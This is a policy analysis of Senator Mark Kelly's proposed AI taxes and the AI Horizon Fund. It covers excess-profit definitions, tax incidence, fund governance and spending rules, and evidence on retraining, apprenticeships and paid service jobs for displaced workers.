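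Kelly's tax might also cause a diplomatic problem. Administrations of both parties have objected to foreign taxes on digital services, arguing that these taxes single out American companies. The United States would find it harder to keep objecting if Congress passed its own tax on digital services.

### How to define excess profit

Kelly says he wants the companies that profit most from AI to pay the most, and an excess profits tax comes closest to doing that. The tax depends on a definition of normal profit, which is difficult to set. There are two common ways to do it.

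One way to measure excess profit is to exempt a certain return on the money invested in the business. If a company has $100 billion invested and the law treats 10 percent as a normal return, its first $10 billion of profit is exempt. If it earns $30 billion, the other $20 billion is excess, and a 30 percent tax would take $6 billion. The other way is to compare the company's profit with its past profits. If it used to earn $18 billion a year, only $12 billion of the $30 billion is excess, and the same tax would take $3.6 billion.

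The United States has used both methods in wartime. A 1917 law exempted a return of 7 to 9 percent on invested capital and taxed profits above that at 20 to 60 percent. In 1940 Congress let companies exempt either a return on capital or 95 percent of their average profit from 1936 to 1939, and by the end of the Second World War the tax rate on profits above the exempt amount was 95 percent. During the Korean War, companies paid an extra 30 percent on profits above a level based on their best three years from 1946 to 1949. Congress ended each tax within a few years of passing it or soon after the fighting stopped.

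Prewar profits gave the wartime taxes a clear baseline because they were a reasonable guide to what a company would have earned without the war. Even so, tens of thousands of companies asked for relief during the Second World War on the grounds that the late 1930s had been unusually bad for them, and officials spent years on the claims.

AI has no such starting date, and the companies have changed more than most wartime manufacturers did. Nvidia earned an average of about $6 billion a year in the three fiscal years ending in January 2023, and about $73 billion in the fiscal year ending in January 2025. Under the historical method, about $67 billion of the $73 billion would be excess. A company founded in 2021 would have no useful profit history.

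Return on capital is hard to measure for a different reason. Much of an AI company's value lies in its models and staff, which accountants mostly don't count as capital. A software company can therefore look much more profitable than an electric utility simply because more of the utility's assets are counted. The same problem arose with trademarks and goodwill under the 1917 law, which counted them only up to a limit.

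The windfall profit tax on crude oil, which Congress passed in 1980, is a more recent and less encouraging precedent. Despite its name, it taxed the part of each barrel's price above a set level, rather than profits. Oil prices then fell, and the tax raised about $80 billion, roughly a fifth of the forecast, before Congress repealed it in 1988.

### Whether AI companies have profits to tax

An obvious objection from Kelly's critics is that the best-known AI companies lose money. *34 Ways to Tax AI* (Ramzanali, 2026), a survey of options published by the Vanderbilt Policy Accelerator, reports that OpenAI, Anthropic and xAI are not profitable and so pay no federal corporate income tax. An excess profits tax would collect nothing from them either, at least for now.

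But Ramzanali adds that other companies in the industry are making much of the money. Alphabet (Google's parent), Amazon, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia profit from selling AI developers the chips and computing they need, and from products that bring AI to the public. Some of the developers' losses are therefore these companies' profits. The tax could raise a lot or almost nothing, depending on how the bill defines an AI company. A definition that covers only companies whose main business is AI models would exempt most of the profit.

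But large profits don't guarantee large tax payments. Ramzanali cites figures from the Institute on Taxation and Economic Policy showing that these five companies received $75 billion in federal tax breaks in 2025. Alphabet paid an effective federal rate of 7.9 percent, Meta 3.6 percent, Microsoft 2.4 percent and Amazon 1.4 percent, compared with the standard rate of 21 percent.

One reason is that companies can deduct the full cost of new equipment in the year they buy it. Suppose a company earns $50 billion before counting the cost of $40 billion in new servers. If it spreads that cost over five years, as it would in its report to shareholders, it deducts $8 billion in the first year and its profit is $42 billion. If it deducts the full cost at once, as tax law allows, its profit is $10 billion. With normal profit set at $15 billion, the company has $27 billion in excess profit by the first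 measure and none by the second.

An excess profits tax that used the income tax's definition of profit would miss many of the companies Kelly wants to tax while they keep building data centers. A tax on the profits they report to shareholders would raise more, but it would also tax money they had already spent on equipment.

The developers may also pay little for some time after they become profitable. Companies can generally use past losses to reduce their taxable income by up to 80 percent a year. A company that loses $50 billion before becoming profitable could shelter a lot of later profit, unless the new tax had stricter rules on deducting past losses.

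Kelly has a decent reason to want three taxes. The usage and advertising taxes would raise money while AI developers are still losing it, and the excess profits tax would raise more if AI becomes as lucrative as investors hope. However, the usage tax would increase the developers' losses in the meantime.

### Who would really pay

Jason Goldman, a former White House chief digital officer, likes the bill partly because the industry pays for it, "so the cost doesn't fall on workers alone". But a taxed company may pass the cost on to customers through higher prices, to staff through lower pay or to shareholders through lower returns. Economists call the final division of the cost the tax incidence.

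Customers would probably bear much of the usage tax. It adds to the cost of every answer a model gives, and a company already losing money has little room to absorb it. Bloomberg Government's *Nations Are Angling for Ways to Tax AI. Defining How Is Elusive* quotes a skeptic who calls an AI excise tax "regressive" because companies would pass it down to consumers. How much companies could pass on would depend partly on the size threshold. If smaller AI companies were exempt, customers could switch to them, and the large ones would have to absorb more of the tax or lose business.

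It is harder to tell who bears a tax on advertising. When Britain introduced a 2 percent tax on digital services in 2020, Google added a 2 percent fee to advertisements shown there. The fee doesn't prove that advertisers bore the tax, because auctions set most of these prices. An advertiser who thinks a click is worth a dollar can respond to the fee by bidding 98 cents. If all advertisers do that, Google collects the fee but loses the same amount in lower bids. A small business that doesn't adjust its bids may well pay more.

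The excess profits tax is the hardest to pass on to customers. If a company makes the most profit by charging $20 a month, $20 is still its most profitable price when the government takes 30 percent of the excess, because 70 percent of a larger profit is more than 70 percent of a smaller one. Gordon and Patel similarly argue that a true windfall tax wouldn't discourage people from using AI, while the cost of a token tax would spread through the economy.

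The cost of the tax would spread because most companies that buy AI use it to make something else. Michel objects in *The AI Panic Is Producing Terrible Tax Ideas* that a tax on AI inputs, such as chips and electricity, raises costs before anyone has produced a final good or service. The same applies to a usage tax when the user is a business. If a hospital pays the tax on its billing software and an insurer pays it on the software that checks the bills, patients may pay for both.

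For this reason, Brookings' *Future tax policy* (2026), by the economists Anton Korinek and Lee Lockwood, favors taxing AI services that people buy for their own use, as a sales tax would, but not the equipment that produces them. On this view, token taxes can work if the final user pays them. Korinek discloses an unpaid role at Anthropic, which would presumably prefer this approach to a tax on its computers, but the principle is standard in economics and long predates AI.

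A tax on personal use fits awkwardly with Kelly's aims, however, because it would fall on a student who asks a chatbot about homework and exempt an employer who uses AI to replace a department. Economists would reply that Congress should choose the tax that does the least damage and spend the money on displaced workers, without trying to punish the employer. That is reasonable if the money reaches them. Still, voters who hear that companies will pay for AI's effects probably don't expect a tax on their own subscriptions.

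### Avoidance and investment

Companies could also avoid each tax in a different way. The simplest way around the usage tax, which AI companies would owe, is for a business to download a free model and run it on its own computers, where no AI company is counting the data. This is more trouble than buying access, so a small tax wouldn't lead many businesses to do it, but a large one might.

Profits are easier to move. A multinational can place its patents and software in a subsidiary in a low-tax country and have its American business pay to use them. Windfall Trust's *A Progressive Global Corporate Tax For the Age of AI* proposes higher rates for the most profitable companies worldwide, because countries that act alone risk losing the revenue. An international agreement already sets a minimum tax of 15 percent on large multinationals, but governments agreed in January 2026 to exempt American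 companies from its main rules. Equitable Growth's *Tackling AI, taxation, and the fair distribution of AI’s benefits* notes that the agreement also doesn't specifically address AI. Advertising revenue is harder to move because it depends on where the viewers are, which is one of the better arguments for taxing it.

Opponents object most that the taxes would slow investment. The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, argues in *Taxing AI Compute Would Be a Mistake* (2026) that supporters of a tax on computing power overlook AI's economic benefits. Albrecht, in *A compute tax is a REALLY dumb idea*, compares such a tax to making ladders expensive to protect people who climb trees with their bare hands. He would rather keep computing power cheap and tax what it helps produce.

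Kelly's bill doesn't tax computers directly, so these arguments only partly apply to it. The usage tax would reduce demand for AI, which would make new data centers somewhat less attractive. The excess profits tax is closer to a tax on coconuts, but it still does some harm because some apparent excess profit is a reward for taking a risk.

Suppose investors can put $10 billion into an AI company that has a one in five chance of returning $100 billion and will otherwise return nothing. On average, they get back $20 billion, twice their investment. If the company succeeds, they make $90 billion, of which the law might treat $89 billion as excess. A 50 percent tax on that excess would take $44.5 billion and leave them with $55.5 billion. A one in five chance of $55.5 billion is worth $11.1 billion, barely more than they invested. At 60 percent, they would lose money on average, because the government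 would tax the gain if the company succeeded but cover none of the loss if it failed.

Congress partly addressed this during the Second World War by letting companies apply losses and unused allowances to earlier years and reclaim some of the tax. That wouldn't help a start-up that had never made a profit. A moderate rate would do less harm. A company like Google would have less reason to complain than a new one, because it has plenty of other profits to set its losses against.

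Ramzanali, who supports AI taxes, argues in reply that the government already pays for part of the AI boom through tax breaks on equipment and data centers and through decades of public research. If so, a new tax would partly cancel that subsidy, and some of the investment it prevented might not have been worth making without the subsidy. He adds that about three-quarters of federal tax revenue comes from taxes on labor, so if AI shifted income from wages to profits, the government would lose revenue just when more people needed help.

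Some supporters of these taxes would welcome slower automation. The Cato Institute (2026), which opposes the taxes, quotes Simon Johnson calling a tax on computing power "a sensible policy lever to consider in order to slow down automation". That isn't Kelly's position, and a tax that slowed AI a lot would leave his fund short of money.

The two sides also disagree about whether current law favors machines over people. Acemoglu and two colleagues estimated in 2020 that the effective tax rate was more than 25 percent on labor and about 5 percent on equipment and software. An employer may replace a worker with software that is slightly worse at the job if doing so saves tax. Tax Foundation's *AI Tax Policy*, which names Kelly among those who have called for AI taxes, disputes that the tax code favors automation. A common reply to Acemoglu's argument is that employers can deduct wages immediately,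 so letting them deduct machines immediately treats the two alike. This is true of the deductions, but payroll taxes apply to workers and not to software.

If the bias is real, though, it applies to all equipment and software, so a special tax on AI is a roundabout way to correct it. Gordon and Patel would instead tax capital more broadly, according to Thomson Reuters' *Experts unpack proliferating AI tax proposals*. ITEP, the institute whose figures Ramzanali uses, also argues for stronger taxes on corporations and investors. These would apply both to an insurance company that profits by replacing its clerks and to the company that sold it the software, without requiring anyone to define AI or measure data. Kelly could pay for his fund this way, but many more companies would have to pay, including some that have gained nothing from AI.

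## The AI Horizon Fund: income, control and spending rules

The money from the three taxes would go into a "dedicated federal trust fund", as Senator Mark Kelly called it when he announced the bill. A federal trust fund is an account in the Treasury's books. It is much weaker than a private trust because Congress can change its rules at any time and the workers it helps don't own the balance.

### From a tax payment to a program

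A search company that owed the advertising tax would pay the Internal Revenue Service (IRS), and the money would go into the same Treasury account as income tax. The Treasury would then credit the AI Horizon Fund with the same amount. If the fund didn't need the money yet, the Treasury would normally issue it government bonds and spend the cash elsewhere. The fund could redeem the bonds when it had a payment to make.

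Money in the fund can be spent only under a law that says what it is for. Roll Call lists three uses in the bill: grants for paid service jobs, support for entrepreneurs and small businesses, and higher unemployment benefits. The benefits would presumably go through the state agencies that already pay them, which is fairly quick. Grants are slower because a federal department has to write rules, invite applications and choose recipients, and the chosen college or city then has to hire people. It could easily take a year or more for a company's money to reach someone's paycheck.

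### What earmarking does and doesn't guarantee

The closest existing match to Kelly's plan is the Black Lung Disability Trust Fund, which Congress set up in the late 1970s. A tax on each ton of coal is earmarked, or reserved, for benefits to miners disabled by lung disease when their former employer is bankrupt or can't be identified. The miners have a legal right to the benefits, so when the tax falls short, the fund borrows from the Treasury with interest to keep paying them.

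The fund borrowed almost every year from 1979, and by 2008 it owed more than $10 billion. In many of those years the tax was enough to pay the benefits, but not the interest on old loans as well. Congress wrote off about $6.5 billion of the debt in 2008 and refinanced the rest. Coal production fell by about half over the next fifteen years, while disabled miners still needed their benefits. Congress also let the tax rate drop by more than half in 2019 and again for most of 2022.

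The earmark reserved the coal tax for miners, but the tax didn't raise enough, and other taxpayers covered part of the gap. The miners still got their money because the law entitled them to it and let the fund borrow. Kelly's bill would need similar provisions to offer laid-off workers the same security.

An earmark also can't stop Congress from cutting other spending on the same purpose. If the fund put $5 billion a year into training and Congress cut $3 billion a year from existing training programs, total training spending would rise by only $2 billion a year. The bill could require Congress to maintain its existing spending, but a later Congress could repeal that requirement too.

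The fund's purpose could also change. It has already shifted away from infrastructure once, and the bill's stated aims of "economic security, quality jobs, and community benefits" could justify many programs.

### The $30 billion start

The new taxes would be slow to bring in money because the IRS would have to write rules for counting data and defining normal profit, and some companies would probably sue. To let the programs start sooner, the bill would give the fund an initial appropriation of $30 billion, which the fund would pay back to the Treasury over time. This is in effect a loan, so in the long run it wouldn't add to what the taxes raise.

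The burden of repayment depends on the terms, which Roll Call doesn't report. Equal payments over ten years would be $3 billion a year without interest, or about $3.7 billion at 4 percent. A fund that collected $30 billion a year could easily make these payments, but one that collected $5 billion would have only about $1.3 billion a year left for workers at the 4 percent rate.

If the taxes raised too little, the fund would have to cut its programs or fall behind on repayment, unless Congress gave it more money or forgave the debt. Falling behind seems most likely, because few voters would notice one government account paying another late, while unemployed people would notice smaller checks. General taxpayers therefore bear the risk of a shortfall, even though Kelly presents the plan as one that industry pays for.

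The roadmap suggested starting the fund with money from outdated federal programs, which would have avoided the debt. But Congress would have had to agree on which programs were outdated, and each presumably has defenders.

### What a revenue estimate needs

As of 25 September 2026, the day after Kelly introduced the bill, his office had not told Roll Call how much the taxes might raise each year. Rough arithmetic shows that the amount depends mostly on the rates.

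Estimating revenue from the usage tax requires the number of 10-kilobyte units. Google said in October 2025 that it was processing about 1.3 quadrillion tokens a month, which is about 6.2 trillion units a year at 2,500 tokens per unit. On that volume, a tax of one cent per unit would raise $62 billion a year, and a hundredth of a cent would raise $620 million. The real base would be quite different, because much of Google's use is abroad and many of those tokens are text that its models read rather than write. An estimate also has to add other companies' use and subtract the uses that a tax as high as one cent would end.

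Revenue from a tax on advertising is easier to estimate. Online advertising in the United States brought in about $259 billion in 2024. If the largest companies took 70 percent of that, a 5 percent tax on their share would raise about $9 billion.

Revenue from the excess profits tax is the hardest to estimate, because doing so requires both a forecast of each company's profits and the bill's definition of a normal profit. Forecasts for a volatile industry can be badly wrong, as they were for the oil tax of 1980.

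Adding the three results together would overstate the total. Companies could probably deduct the usage and advertising taxes as business costs, so they would report less profit and owe less in other taxes. The Joint Committee on Taxation, which prepares Congress's official estimates, usually assumes that such taxes reduce other federal revenue by a fifth to a quarter of what they collect. The Treasury might credit the fund with $9 billion from advertising while total federal revenue rose by only about $7 billion.

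### When income falls and need rises

The fund's main weakness is that its income would depend on how well technology companies do, while the need for it would depend on how many people are out of work. Kelly's plan works best if AI companies make large profits by replacing workers, because income and need would then rise together. In that case, a tax on AI would collect money that taxes on wages would miss.

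But AI could replace many workers without making AI companies rich. If several companies sell equally good models, competition pushes prices down, and much of the gain goes to the employers that use the models or to those employers' customers. An excess profits tax on AI companies would not capture this gain. The usage tax would do better because it counts data rather than dollars, so income from it could keep growing while prices fell.

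In an ordinary recession, income falls while need rises. Federal revenue from the corporate income tax fell from $370 billion in fiscal year 2007 to $138 billion in 2009. Spending on unemployment benefits rose from about $33 billion in 2007 to about $160 billion in 2010, partly because Congress extended the benefits. Online advertising fell only about 3 percent in 2009, but it was still taking business from newspapers then and has less room to do so now.

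A collapse of the AI boom would be even worse for the fund. Technology companies would lay people off and stop building data centers just as their profits and their customers' use of AI fell. Senator Mark Kelly says in the roadmap that he wants to avoid a "short-lived AI bubble", but his fund would be weakest just after such a bubble burst.

Suppose the fund takes in and spends $20 billion in a normal year, and a recession cuts its income to $14 billion and raises the spending needed to $30 billion. The gap would be $16 billion a year, so the shortfall over two such years would exceed the initial appropriation, which the fund might already have spent.

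Representative Casar's rival bill would raise the tax rate on AI when unemployment rises, so that his jobs program could grow with the need. That makes sense if AI is causing the unemployment. If the cause is high interest rates or an AI crash, the higher tax would hit companies already struggling and might not raise much money. Ramzanali's list of options includes taxes on employers that lay people off. These would also rise with need, but they too would hit employers in a slump.

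Saving in good years would help, but a fund that saved a tenth of its $20 billion income would need eight years to cover one year's gap. It would be better to let the fund borrow from the Treasury automatically when unemployment passes a set level and repay the money when unemployment falls. The Tax Foundation stresses that AI's possible economic effects range widely, and a borrowing rule would work in more of those cases than a tax aimed at one of them. However, the black lung fund shows the danger of letting interest pile up, and Congress would have to accept that the public is lending to the AI Horizon Fund.

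### Who would control the money

According to Roll Call, a council of AI experts would oversee the fund, with some members from labor, higher education and workforce development. The article doesn't say who would appoint the members, or whether the council would decide which programs get money or only give advice.

The council's powers affect who can appoint its members. Under the Constitution, only the president, the courts and the heads of departments can appoint officials who exercise significant federal power, so leaders in Congress couldn't choose the members of a council that awarded grants. They could choose them if the council only gave advice, but then officials such as the labor secretary could ignore it. Senator Bernie Sanders, a Vermont independent, has proposed a public fund that would own shares in AI companies. Under his bill, the president would nominate a seven-member commission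 from a bipartisan list provided by Congress, and the Senate would confirm it.

Even a council with real power would have little say over unemployment benefits, because the law would set the amount and states would pay everyone who qualified. It would mainly influence grants, and it might also monitor AI. In a statement published by Senator Kelly's office, Stephen Roe Lewis, governor of the Gila River Indian Community in Arizona, praises the bill for "ensuring consistent monitoring of AI advancements", though he doesn't say who would do it.

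In the roadmap, Kelly wanted the fund's governance "insulated from short-term political or business pressures". Long, staggered terms would give some protection from politics, since no president could replace the whole council at once. A ban on firing members without good cause would give more, but the Supreme Court has become less willing to uphold such bans. In 2020 it ruled that the president could dismiss the head of the Consumer Financial Protection Bureau at will, and in 2025 it let President Trump remove members of two independent boards while their lawsuits continued.

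The roadmap listed industry among the groups that would guide the fund. Roll Call doesn't mention industry seats on the council, but AI companies could still have influence through AI experts, many of whom work for them or own shares in them.

Labor and college members of the council would have a stake in its grants. Randi Weingarten, president of the American Federation of Teachers, welcomed the bill for "bringing labor and workers to the table", and a Teamsters local in Arizona praised its support for apprenticeships. Unions help run apprenticeships and colleges run training courses, so these members might be dividing up money that their own organizations had applied for. They are still worth including because they know better than most people which programs work. Members could leave the room when their own organization's application came up, and the council could publish its reasons for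 each grant.

### Mandatory spending or yearly votes

The roadmap calls for mandatory spending, which suits unemployment benefits because claims can jump within weeks and people can't wait for a yearly vote. It also helps apprenticeships, which often last several years and are hard to plan if the money might stop halfway through. Yearly funding can lapse, as it did in the fall of 2025, when Congress failed to agree on spending and much of the government shut down for 43 days.

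Congress can still limit mandatory spending or let it lapse, though. It did both with Trade Adjustment Assistance, a mandatory program for people who lost jobs to foreign trade. Kelly calls the program underfunded, and one reason is that Congress capped its training money. Congress then let it lapse in July 2022, and it stopped accepting new groups of workers. Presidents can also withhold money. In 2025 the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal spending for Congress, found that the Trump administration had illegally withheld money that Congress had already provided for electric-vehicle chargers. A benefit that people can claim by right is harder to withhold than a grant that officials have yet to award.

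The best reason for yearly votes is that nobody knows which jobs AI will affect or which programs will help. A law that fixed training money for ten years could keep paying for courses in work that AI had learned to do by the third year. If AI companies prospered and few people lost their jobs, the fund would keep collecting money for a problem that hadn't appeared, while Congress might have more urgent uses for it. Yearly votes let Congress stop programs that aren't working, although it often renews them without looking closely.

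Kelly could set different rules for different programs. Unemployment benefits could be mandatory spending, with the power to borrow in a recession. Training and service grants could get money for perhaps four or five years at a time, long enough to finish an apprenticeship, and then expire unless Congress found the results good enough to renew them.

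## Training, apprenticeships and paid service jobs

When Kelly presented his roadmap in 2025, he said "the biggest thing" was a plan for retraining people for other jobs, according to excerpts from his office. The federal government has paid for retraining for decades, and economists have studied the results fairly closely. Courses for people who lost their jobs have often raised their pay little or not at all. A few programs have done much better, mostly by preparing people for jobs that particular employers were trying to fill. The AI Horizon Fund's choice of programs could therefore matter as much as the amount it spent.

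### What the plan would pay for

The roadmap offers different help at each stage of a career. Students would get youth apprenticeships and "stackable" credentials, short qualifications that add up to a larger one. The fund could reward employers that work with unions and colleges to train staff whose jobs are changing. People who lose their jobs would get earlier notice, then retraining or help starting a business.

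The bill seems to keep this structure. In statements collected by Senator Kelly's office, Arizona State University president Michael Crow says the bill addresses AI literacy, college education and mid-career workers. Governor Lewis of the Gila River Indian Community mentions apprentices and entrepreneurs.

Much of the training would reach people through American Job Centers, the public offices that help people look for work. The centers can already give some jobseekers an individual training account, which works like a voucher for an approved course. Kelly wants to expand these accounts. He would also require the public workforce system to offer AI literacy courses and AI "bootcamps".

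The Labor Department has already announced a free AI literacy course, so the fund would have to pay for something better. The Federation of American Scientists' *Establishing the Colorado Applied AI Workforce Initiative* argues that jobseekers need more than a weekend crash course, with practice in choosing suitable tasks, protecting data and checking what the AI produces. That sounds right, but there is little evidence yet that AI courses of any length lead to jobs. They are probably more useful to a bookkeeper whose firm is adopting AI than to one whose job is no longer needed.

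Kelly also wants training programs across the country to share curricula and tests, so that an employer in Georgia will trust a certificate from Arizona. This would help, but many certificates have little value even in the state where people earn them. In 2025 the Burning Glass Institute found that only about one in eight of the credentials it examined significantly raised pay. Many jobs that require a human presence, such as nursing and teaching, also need a state license, which a shared curriculum doesn't replace.

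### How earlier retraining programs did

Trade Adjustment Assistance, the program for people who lost jobs to foreign trade, is the closest precedent for retraining people who lose jobs to AI. It offered long training courses and extra months of income support. Kelly writes in the roadmap that it "too often failed workers", and the best-known evaluation is harsher.

Peter Schochet and colleagues at the research firm Mathematica (2012) compared participants with similar people who had claimed ordinary unemployment benefits. In the fourth year after losing their jobs, participants earned about $3,300 less than the comparison group. The researchers estimated that the program's net cost to society was about $54,000 per participant.

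But the two groups may have differed in ways that the researchers couldn't measure. A furniture worker whose industry is moving abroad has worse prospects than most people of the same age and former wage who claim unemployment benefits. So the participants might have done worse than the other group even without the program.

Benjamin Hyman (2018) found a way around this problem in *Can Displaced Labor Be Retrained?*. Before workers could join, a Labor Department investigator had to confirm that trade had cost them their jobs, and some investigators approved many more cases than others. Which investigator handled a case was largely a matter of luck, so Hyman could compare workers who drew a lenient investigator with similar workers who drew a strict one.

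Hyman found that workers gave up about $10,000 in income while they trained but earned about $50,000 more over ten years. Their earnings advantage shrank over time and was gone by the tenth year. This result is more convincing than the 2012 one because the comparison is closer to a lottery. It suggests that Kelly is too hard on the program, which may have served people fairly well once they got in. It also suggests that the benefits of retraining wear off, which is worrying for anyone planning to retrain people while AI is changing the work.

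Hyman's estimate covers the whole package, including income support, so it doesn't show how much the courses alone helped. The package also included wage insurance, which paid workers over 50 half the difference between their old wage and a lower new one, up to a limit. Hyman, Brian Kovak and Adam Leive later compared workers just above and below the age cutoff and found that wage insurance got people back to work faster. Kelly's roadmap doesn't mention wage insurance.

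The largest randomized study of federal workforce services is less encouraging about training. Kenneth Fortson and colleagues at Mathematica (2017) followed more than 35,000 people who sought help in 28 areas from 2011 to 2013. A lottery assigned each person to one of three groups. The first could get only basic services, such as job listings. The second could also get one-on-one help from staff, and the third could get all of this plus money for training. Access to one-on-one help raised earnings over the next 30 months by 7 to 20 percent, depending on the data source. Adding access to training money didn't raise earnings further.

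Many people who got no training money from the program paid for a course another way, such as with a federal student grant, so the study shows the effect of offering extra money rather than the effect of training compared with none. That is still what Congress needs to know when deciding whether to expand individual training accounts. Thirty months is also a short time to judge a course that keeps someone out of work for the first year, and the trade workers in Hyman's study took a while to see a net gain.

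A separate experiment tested how much control jobseekers should have over their training accounts. Nearly 8,000 of them, at eight sites, got different combinations of money and advice. Six to eight years later, those whose counselors could steer them toward courses with a good expected return were earning more than those in the usual system. The group with higher earnings could also get larger grants, so the advice may not explain the whole difference.

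The subject people study also matters. Louis Jacobson, Robert LaLonde and Daniel Sullivan (2005) examined records of displaced workers in Washington State who went to community college. A year of classes raised long-term earnings by about 9 percent for men and 13 percent for women. A year of technical, math and science courses raised them by about 14 percent for men and 29 percent for women, while less technical courses added little. People chose their own courses, so some of the difference may reflect who chose the technical ones.

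Even good training usually makes up only part of the pay lost in a layoff. If someone who earned $60,000 can then find work only at $45,000, training that raises the new wage by 9 to 13 percent adds about $4,000 to $6,000 a year, or roughly a third of the $15,000 lost.

### Why some training works much better

The best results come from sector programs, which train people for jobs in one industry with help from the employers that do the hiring. In *Why Do Sectoral Employment Programs Work?* (2022), Lawrence Katz and colleagues reviewed four randomized trials and found that earnings rose by 14 to 39 percent in the year after training. Most of the gain came from people getting better-paid jobs rather than from more people working.

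Year Up, one of these programs, gives young adults about six months of classes and then a six-month internship at a company. In a trial with 2,544 applicants, those who won a place later earned about $7,000 to $8,000 a year more than those who didn't, and the gain lasted at least several years. The program cost about $28,000 per person, and the companies that took interns covered more than half.

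Year Up mostly trained people for technical support, financial operations and other office work. The trial enrolled people in 2013 and 2014, and AI can now do much of what they learned. The program might not produce the same gains today if companies have stopped hiring beginners for these jobs.

Project QUEST in San Antonio is a more reassuring example, because it mainly prepared people for nursing and other health jobs. It paid for college courses that often lasted more than a year, and gave students regular counseling. Nine years after a trial with 410 people began, those who had won a place earned about $5,000 a year more than the others.

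But training people for health care jobs doesn't always raise their earnings. Between 2010 and 2015, the federal government funded such training for people on low incomes through Health Profession Opportunity Grants. A randomized study of nearly 14,000 applicants to 42 local programs found that the grants increased training but had no detectable effect on earnings after six years. Many of the courses were short and led to low-paid work as a nursing assistant, and many applicants who were randomly denied a place found similar courses elsewhere. QUEST students more often trained for jobs that required a license and paid much better.

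Successful sector programs are also selective. In one set of trials, providers accepted only about one in five applicants. The lottery took place after screening, so screening doesn't invalidate the results, but the gains apply to people who passed. A 55-year-old insurance clerk who hasn't taken a math test since high school might not pass, or might not gain as much. If the fund expanded these programs quickly, they would have to accept a wider range of students and recruit many more employers as partners.

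The roadmap's example is the Maricopa community colleges' Quick Start course near Phoenix, which prepares people for entry-level jobs as semiconductor technicians. The colleges developed it with Intel, which has factories nearby. Like good sector programs, the course is connected to an employer. It takes 10 days, or about 40 hours, which is short enough for a laid-off worker who can't go long without a paycheck.

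But 40 hours is very little training compared with Year Up or QUEST, so similar gains are unlikely. The course is probably most useful as a cheap way for people to find out whether they like factory work and for employers to find people who show up. Its value also depends on when factories hire. A new plant may take years to build, and a certificate doesn't help much if the jobs open 18 months after the course ends.

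### Apprenticeships

An apprentice has a job from the first day, learns from experienced workers and attends some classes. The employer pays the wages, which rise as the apprentice learns. In a union apprenticeship, unions and employers usually run the training together. The fund could pay for classes, equipment or part of the wages, but it couldn't create apprenticeships without employers willing to hire.

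The roadmap calls the union model "proven", which is a little strong. Debbie Reed and colleagues at Mathematica (2012) studied registered apprenticeships, which meet federal or state standards, in ten states. In the sixth year after starting, apprentices earned about $6,600 more than similar people who hadn't taken part. But the researchers compared people who stayed in an apprenticeship for different lengths of time, rather than randomly assigning them, and those who stay may be more capable or have better employers. Also, fewer than half of apprentices finish.

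Employers seem to benefit as well. In an evaluation of a federal apprenticeship program, the median employer got back about $144 for every $100 it spent, counting the apprentice's work after training ended. The figure comes from fewer than a hundred employers, all of which had chosen to take apprentices, so it may not hold for companies that would need persuading to take them.

Apprenticeships suit the roadmap's energy plans because data centers and power lines need electricians. They are harder to extend to the office jobs where entry-level hiring has fallen. An accounting firm that no longer needs juniors to check invoices has little reason to take on an apprentice to do it. A subsidy might persuade it to hire one, but the firm would also have to find work a beginner could learn from.

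### Paid service jobs that lead to careers

The bill includes a grant program for people who want to enter work that may be hard for AI to do. Roll Call quotes the bill as funding "paid service-to-career pathways". These would lead to jobs that require workers to be present in person, use judgment, communicate well and build trusting relationships. Classroom aides, home health workers and youth counselors seem to be examples.

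Gene Sperling, who endorsed the plan, describes it as a major expansion of national service. He thinks it could give experience and managerial skills to young people "squeezed out by AI". Reverend Al Sharpton, another supporter, praises "paid work that carries a credential".

Roll Call doesn't say who would employ these workers or how employers and the fund would split the cost. AmeriCorps, the main federal service program, is one possible model. A charity, school or public agency recruits and supervises the members, and a federal grant pays much of the cost. Full-time members get a living allowance of roughly $20,000 for the year and about $7,400 for education afterward. The law doesn't treat them as employees, so they generally can't claim unemployment benefits when their term ends. If Kelly used this model unchanged, someone who finished a service year and couldn't find a job might not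 qualify for the bill's higher benefits.

Alternatively, a hospital or school district could hire the worker at a normal wage, and the fund could pay part of that wage for a year. This would be more like an apprenticeship. The employer would have more reason to train someone it expected to keep, but it might use the grant to fill a job it would have filled anyway. AmeriCorps rules forbid organizations from replacing their staff with members, and Kelly's program would need a similar rule.

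Michael D. Smith (2026), who led AmeriCorps under President Biden, uses the headline of his Fortune essay, *I spent years running AmeriCorps*, to call service the best job training in America. His other claim, that we can act without knowing exactly how AI will change entry-level work, is easier to support.

In a randomized trial in the 1990s, young people who got a place in a conservation or service corps were more likely to have worked in the following months than those who didn't. But a larger trial of 21 corps, published in 2011, found few effects on later employment or education. Many of the participants had left school early, so the effects might be larger or smaller for a laid-off programmer or a new graduate.

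Britain tried something quite close to Kelly's idea after the financial crisis. From 2009 its Future Jobs Fund paid up to £6,500 for each six-month job that benefited the community, mostly for unemployed people aged 18 to 24. It created about 105,000 jobs. The government's evaluation found that two years after starting, participants were 11 percentage points more likely to have an unsubsidized job than similar young people who hadn't taken part. It estimated the benefit to society at £7,750 per participant.

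That is a good result for a six-month job, though the evaluation compared people matched by their records rather than assigning them by lottery. In a randomized trial in New York, about 2,700 young people who were neither working nor in school applied for short paid internships. The internships raised employment during the first year, but the effect then faded.

Another advantage of paid service jobs is that a grant for an additional job doesn't take an opening from someone else, at least while the grant lasts. Training might. If twenty people apply for ten openings, training five of the applicants may only change who gets hired, and a trial of individual workers can't measure that effect. Bruno Crépon and colleagues (2013) found signs of it in France, where they varied the share of unemployed graduates who got help with their job search across 235 areas. Some of the gains for people who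 got help came at the expense of those who didn't.

A paid service job can lead to a permanent one only if someone has money for the position. Schools, care homes and youth programs rely heavily on public budgets, and they may need more staff without being able to pay for them. The pay is also often low. The typical home health or personal care aide earned about $35,000 a year in 2024, so a career would need a route to better-paid work, such as nursing. In *No-Regrets Bets*, Fain (2026) points to EDvance College, where early childhood educators can earn a degree through an apprenticeship and increase their pay. The bill could encourage such routes by holding back part of each grant until the worker has a permanent job.

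Service jobs are also expensive to provide in large numbers. If each one cost $40,000 a year, including supervision, $1 billion would pay for 25,000 jobs. The Burning Glass Institute estimates the shortfall in white-collar work at 1.5 million people, and service jobs for that many would cost $60 billion a year. The program could help many young people, but probably not most of those who can't find a first job.

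### Help with starting a business

The bill would also support entrepreneurs and small businesses. Some displaced workers would do well working for themselves, especially if AI lets one person do the bookkeeping, advertising and customer service that once took several people. But free business courses haven't achieved much. In Project GATE, a federal experiment that began in 2003, more than 4,000 people applied for business training and advice, and a lottery decided who got it. The training led to a few more businesses at first, but after five years the two groups differed little.

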